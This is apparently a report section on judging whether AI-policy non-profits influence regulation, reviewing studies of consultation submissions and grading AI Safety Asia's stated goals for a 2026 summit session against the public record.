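*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation and found that businesses were less likely than other respondents to express concern about AI and more likely to favour innovation over protection. It did not measure whose preferences the final AI Act reflected.

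### Comparing submissions with final rules

In text comparison, researchers look for wording or ideas that appear in both submissions and final rules. They can read the documents themselves or use software to process thousands of them. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied this approach to the AI Act. It sorted the views in the 2020 submissions by theme, grouped respondents with similar views and compared those views with the Act adopted in 2024.

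The groups of respondents cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Ideas about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were better preserved in the final text than broad statements about values or strategy. This supports the advice to send officials specific wording, but part of the result may simply reflect that laws consist largely of duties and procedures. They would resemble submissions on those subjects even if no official had read them. Lake does not claim that the submissions caused the final text.

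*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 consultations on AI by ten US federal agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short attachments, near-identical campaign letters and other unsuitable files. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand.

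Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall. Civil society groups, universities and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study measured the evidence officials received, but not whether they used it. It also included only consultations that led to a government response, so it cannot show how often agencies ignore a consultation altogether.

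A mention in an official document may be weak evidence that an organisation changed policy. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments they have rejected, which helps them defend a rule in court. A non-profit named in a final rule therefore needs to check whether the agency accepted its argument.

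Aaronson and Moreno used a simpler method. They looked for public evidence that officials in three countries had used the comments sent to their consultations, and found little. Officials may have used comments without acknowledging them, but respondents could not tell. Non-profits sent 65 of the 447 submissions that Australia published, 17 of 326 in a US consultation on open models, and 3 of 73 in Colombia.

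Text comparison works best for detailed public proposals. It misses private conversations, and a common source can look like influence. For example, if a non-profit and a ministry both copy a definition from the OECD, their texts will match even if they have never been in contact.

### Grading AISA's goals for the India summit

AI Safety Asia (AISA) set unusually specific goals for its February 2026 session on AI crises, which makes them easier to grade than a broad aim to influence debate. The table shows grades for the targets in AISA's funding proposal and for the intermediate work it promised.

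| Promise | Level | Public record by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministerial-level session | Access | Session held; no serving minister among the named speakers | Partly met |
| Two or three follow-up calls | Access | No public record found | Unknown |
| A memo for attendees within ten working days | Activity | Private by design | Unknown |
| Three or four concrete proposals in joint design with governments or institutions | Early work towards a change in text | No public record found | Not shown |
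| Confirmed backing from a senior decision-maker for at least one proposal | Access | No public record found | Not shown |

A finding of "not shown" leaves open whether AI Safety Asia (AISA) succeeded. AISA issued its press release on 2 March, 13 days after the session and a day before the memo was due, which was probably too early to announce a joint proposal. The lack of a public result nine months later is more worrying, but governments often keep early plans private.

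AISA could meet its main target by working with three universities and no government, because "institutions" count as partners. It also set no deadline for the proposals, so nobody can say when it has missed that target.

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The proposal overlaps with the session's theme. Participating countries would exchange information securely and agree on categories of incident, including near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report.

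AISA could have contributed, because Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's technology regulator spoke at its session. But the proposals are only loosely similar. At the session, Audrey Tang suggested a hotline to help governments manage a crisis as it happened, while Wong's pilot would help them learn from past failures.

The idea could also have reached Wong by many other routes. Singapore's digital minister was on AI Safety Connect's panel in New Delhi, where the head of the OECD supported a shared reporting system. Singapore also signed the September call led by Norway and Finland, and Wong made the proposal at a follow-up meeting.

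Lee had also appeared with AISA's staff on a Brookings panel about their 2025 report. If AISA influenced Lee, it may have done so before the summit session. No public evidence connects Wong's proposal to AISA, so the proposal should not count as a result of the session.

Other organisations run similar events for officials, which makes it even harder to assign credit for a later policy change. About 40 people from a dozen economies attended an AI exercise that the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council held in August alongside a meeting of senior APEC officials in Dalian (Luo and Miailhe, 2026). If one of their governments later adopts a crisis plan, both AISA and the council could plausibly claim to have helped.

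### Evidence that would settle the open questions

AISA could answer most of the questions about its goals with documents it probably already has:

- a dated list of the proposals, with the partner and the person responsible for each
- the dates of the follow-up calls and the institutions that took part
- the memo, with confidential details removed
- a statement from a senior official saying which proposal they support and what they have agreed to do

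The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which offered to pay for the session, could ask for these and publish a summary. To support any claim about Singapore's pilot, a researcher would also need early drafts and interviews with the officials who wrote them.

Closed events can produce public findings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with a simulated AI-enabled cyberattack. AISA could likewise publish what participants learned without attributing remarks to anyone.

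### A checklist for claims of influence

A funder or journalist can put these questions to any organisation:

1. **Is the claim about activity, access, text or conduct?** AISA's figure of 2,000 professionals "engaged" describes activity.
2. **What exactly changed?** Ask for the clause, budget or decision, and for the version before it.
3. **When did the organisation make its request?** Look for a dated document from before the decision.
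4. **What did officials already want?** Check their earlier speeches and drafts.
5. **Who else asked for it?** Find out what this organisation added.
6. **Who can confirm its role?** An official who gains nothing from the claim is a better witness than a partner or funder.
7. **What did it ask for and not get?** A list containing only successes is probably incomplete.
8. **Has anyone acted differently since?** If it is too early to tell, agree on a date to check again.
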